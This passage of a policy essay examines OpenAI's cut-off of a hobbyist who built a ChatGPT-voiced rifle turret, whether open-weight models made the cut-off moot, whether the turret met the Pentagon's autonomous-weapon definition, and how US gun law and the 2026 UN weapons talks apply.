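Official inspectors with security clearance could do better than either OpenAI or the press. The principles call for high-risk projects to give them access, and for audit logs where the risk warrants it. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, from August 2026, promised oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. These commitments are useful if governments take them up. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual projects to form a kind of "case law", but it has promised to share those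 precedents only within the company, subject to secrecy rules. It could therefore approve an armed system without the public learning of the decision.

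## The view that the cut-off made little difference

Many of the engineers who discussed the turret online doubted that the cut-off mattered, although OpenAI's defenders and critics both treat it as important. They thought ChatGPT was the least important part of the machine and that STS 3D could easily replace it if he wanted to keep controlling the rifle by voice.

Those who thought the cut-off made little difference were mostly right about the turret. A gun that turns and fires needs a mount, motors and some way to aim, and OpenAI supplied none of these. But a company can have good reasons to withdraw from a project it cannot stop, and those reasons get stronger as AI models become better at interpreting camera images.

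### How much the turret needed ChatGPT

A commenter called KaiserPro wrote in *Hobbyist Builds AI-Assisted Rifle Robot Using ChatGPT*, "The AI part is a sideshow." KaiserPro argued that such a machine really needs to be able to track objects, and that turning speech into directions adds little. Another commenter, chasd00, thought that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could have done the same job.

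Earlier hobby projects support this view. By 2012, ten years before ChatGPT came out, hobbyists were making camera-guided turrets that shot harmless things such as paintballs or water. A later builder made a foam-dart copy of a sentry gun from the video game *Team Fortress 2*. STS 3D had also apparently worked on tracking before he added a language model.

ChatGPT did add tolerance for loose wording. An older voice assistant works best when the user says a phrase that its programmer expected. STS 3D told the rifle that "we're" under attack and that it should respond accordingly, and it moved. If he had prepared the movements for that exact sentence, this advantage largely disappears. A commenter called throw5959 found it noteworthy that one product could handle so many different tasks with minimal adjustment. That saves the builder work, but it doesn't make the gun faster or more accurate.

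Tangermann therefore exaggerated when he wrote that the turret showed how "consumer-grade AI technology" could "easily be leveraged for violent purposes". The consumer AI handled spoken commands and replies, while the capacity for violence came from the rifle and from the engineer's skill with motors, which few consumers have.

### Replacing the model

If STS 3D wanted to keep the voice, he had other ways to get it. One Hacker News commenter questioned how well OpenAI could keep out a banned customer who returned under another identity. Another, mmcwilliams, replied that the company could look for suspicious requests as well as familiar names. OpenAI has not published how often banned developers return, so either could be right.

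Open-weight models are a harder problem for OpenAI because anyone can download one and run it on their own machine, where the company that made it can't see the requests or switch it off. Gizmodo pointed out that plenty of these models could control the turret, and several people on Hacker News agreed.

The timing also supports the sceptics' view, because OpenAI cut off STS 3D at about the time when its leading models were easiest to replace. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* averaged four benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, the month before the cut-off. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, on a scale where the best result of the period on each benchmark counts as 100. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, likewise found that the gap between open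 and closed models was smallest around January 2025.

The gap was still short in 2026. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January of that year at four months on its index, which combines many measures of what a model can do. The 17-benchmark comparison estimated a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Private tests may be the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

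Whether the gap is four months or ten hardly matters for a voice-controlled turret, though. Benchmarks of leading models include hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, while the turret's model had to match a short sentence to one of a few commands, such as turning left or right. A model can be years behind the best at mathematics and still do that reliably. The builder would also need software to recognise speech and speak the reply, but neither requires a leading language model.

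Another weakness in the design, according to Mmcwilliams, was that a supplier's decision or an internet outage could disable the turret. That alone would keep anyone who seriously wanted a weapon from depending on OpenAI. The cut-off therefore worked best against a man making entertaining videos, who was probably not the greatest danger.

### Whether the turret was an autonomous weapon

The cut-off would matter more if OpenAI's model had been choosing what to shoot. Some coverage suggested something close to that. Tangermann wrote about an AI-powered rifle "that can fire at will", and Gizmodo about "DIY autonomous killing machines".

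The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody activates it. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track those targets or time its own shots, as long as a person keeps control of the selection.

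In the first clip, STS 3D chose the directions himself, and the model probably had no image of the room to pick a target from. The model may have decided how many shots to fire, but that is not target selection under the directive. The rifle in this clip was closer to a remote-controlled gun than to an autonomous weapon.

The balloon clip is harder to classify. STS 3D asked for colour tracking on black, and the gun fired at black balloons. Under the directive, a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class of targets. "Anything black" sounds like a general class. If the turret found the balloons and selected which to hit, with no further order, it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

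STS 3D could reply that he meant those particular balloons, presumably put there for the purpose, and had therefore selected a discrete group. The directive leaves room for this argument because, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observed in July 2026, the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly an operator must define a group. But his intention would not have limited what the turret targeted. A tracker that follows black would presumably also follow a black jacket if someone wearing one walked into view. The better reading is that the turret was autonomous in this clip, unless he approved each shot separately, and the published description doesn't make clear whether he did.

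ChatGPT had the least to do in the clip in which the turret was probably autonomous, since it most likely just switched on a tracker. A weapon can meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous without advanced AI. Just Security gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and attack enemy radar by itself in the early 1990s and arguably met that definition.

The definitions may have changed since then. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether a new version exists, but the 2023 wording was in force when STS 3D made his videos.

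### What a refusal can still achieve

A Slashdot reader called Ol Olsoc put the sceptical view most bluntly, in a comment under the site's excerpt from Tangermann's article: "If it can be done, it will be done." The reader thought it naive to expect any control over AI. But the same reasoning would imply that shops should leave their doors unlocked because some people steal despite the law, which few would accept.

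OpenAI's defenders can accept that STS 3D had alternatives and still think it was right to refuse him. The commenter swatcoder's argument that refusal helps keep such uses from seeming normal applies even if the cut-off didn't prevent any shots.

Gizmodo drew a comparison with photocopiers, which are designed not to copy banknotes. This stops people who would try it on impulse, though not skilled counterfeiters. A similar obstacle could work for AI models, since OpenAI's product combined listening, interpreting and speaking in one service, and a replacement would take some effort to put together.

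However, the comparison makes OpenAI's cut-off look more effective than it was, for two reasons. A ban on copying money works because so many manufacturers build it into their machines, whereas a developer cut off by OpenAI can download another model. And anyone able to build a motorised rifle mount could probably install different software. Cutting off access would do more good where the hardware takes no skill, as with a ready-to-fly drone. A Hacker News commenter called Spooky23 worried about this, arguing that cheap drones and 3D printing had put dangerous tools within many more people's reach.

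The case for refusing gets stronger if the model also finds the targets. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's models could already interpret images as well as sound, although STS 3D's turret is not known to have used that ability. A model that could recognise people or objects from a spoken description could take over choosing targets, which KaiserPro considered the part that mattered. A company that refused to supply it would withhold something the builder needed, rather than just a convenient way to give orders.

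Open-weight models will also limit this benefit. If they follow the leading closed models by a few months, a refusal by OpenAI delays access to any new ability by only about that long. The delay still helps, because it gives governments and other companies time to prepare.

### Gun law and the private builder

American gun law is the obvious place to look for a firmer limit than a company can set, and it applied to STS 3D before and after the cut-off. But much of it concerns who may own a gun and how the gun fires, and changing the AI model that relays the order makes little difference to either.

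The federal rule most relevant to a motor-fired gun is the National Firearms Act's definition of a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". Federal law bars private citizens from owning almost any machine gun made since May 1986. A motor makes the definition hard to apply. If the motor presses an ordinary trigger once for every shot, the owner can argue that the rifle is still semi-automatic. A prosecutor could answer that the real trigger is whatever starts the motor, so one command fires several shots.

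In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court read the definition of a machine gun narrowly, ruling that a bump stock, an accessory that lets a shooter fire faster, does not turn a rifle into one. But that case concerned a person's finger on the trigger, so it doesn't settle what counts as the trigger when a motor fires the rifle. The press coverage also doesn't explain how STS 3D's turret fired the rifle, so it is unclear whether his machine was legal.

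States have their own gun laws, some much stricter. Many states ban hunting by remote control over the internet, so lawmakers can regulate remotely fired guns when a particular use alarms them. Those bans would not cover a man who stands next to his own rifle and shoots at a wall.

No prosecution or lawsuit over the turret is known. Tangermann's articles don't mention one, and STS 3D announced a turret company under the same handle seven months later. OpenAI's cut-off is the only sanction he is known to have faced, and no public authority is known to have acted, which weakens the claim that the cut-off made no difference.

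Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, so a private builder does not need the approvals it requires. If the Pentagon wanted to turn an ordinary rifle into an autonomous weapon, three senior officials would normally have to approve the project before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before troops used it. The directive makes exceptions, including for some supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks.

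### The UN talks

Tangermann also mentioned the United Nations' appeals to world leaders to keep AI from controlling weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-member treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Treaties place duties on governments, so they can apply to a hobbyist only indirectly, by requiring governments to pass criminal laws at home, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

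No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and states are still arguing about whether to create such a ban. The existing laws of war apply to these weapons as they do to others, so whether a strike is a crime depends on the attack. Gizmodo therefore overstated the law when it wrote that drones that strike without human input are "of course, a war crime".

Countries argued about rules for autonomous weapons for most of a week in Geneva in November 2026, at the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

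The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement included no commitment to make the accord binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

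Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text became weaker overnight. The majority first sought negotiations on a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an "instrument" that included prohibitions and restrictions, which already left its legal status open. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his disappointment is to be expected, but Reuters and ABC News reported the same outcome.

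A stronger agreement might still not have covered much of what STS 3D did. The proposed rules concerned weapons that identify and attack targets with some degree of autonomy. That could describe the turret in the balloon clip, but probably not a rifle that fires to the left because its owner has told it the enemy is there. Since the United States opposed binding rules, American hobbyists are unlikely to face new limits from the Geneva talks before 2028, if they ever do.
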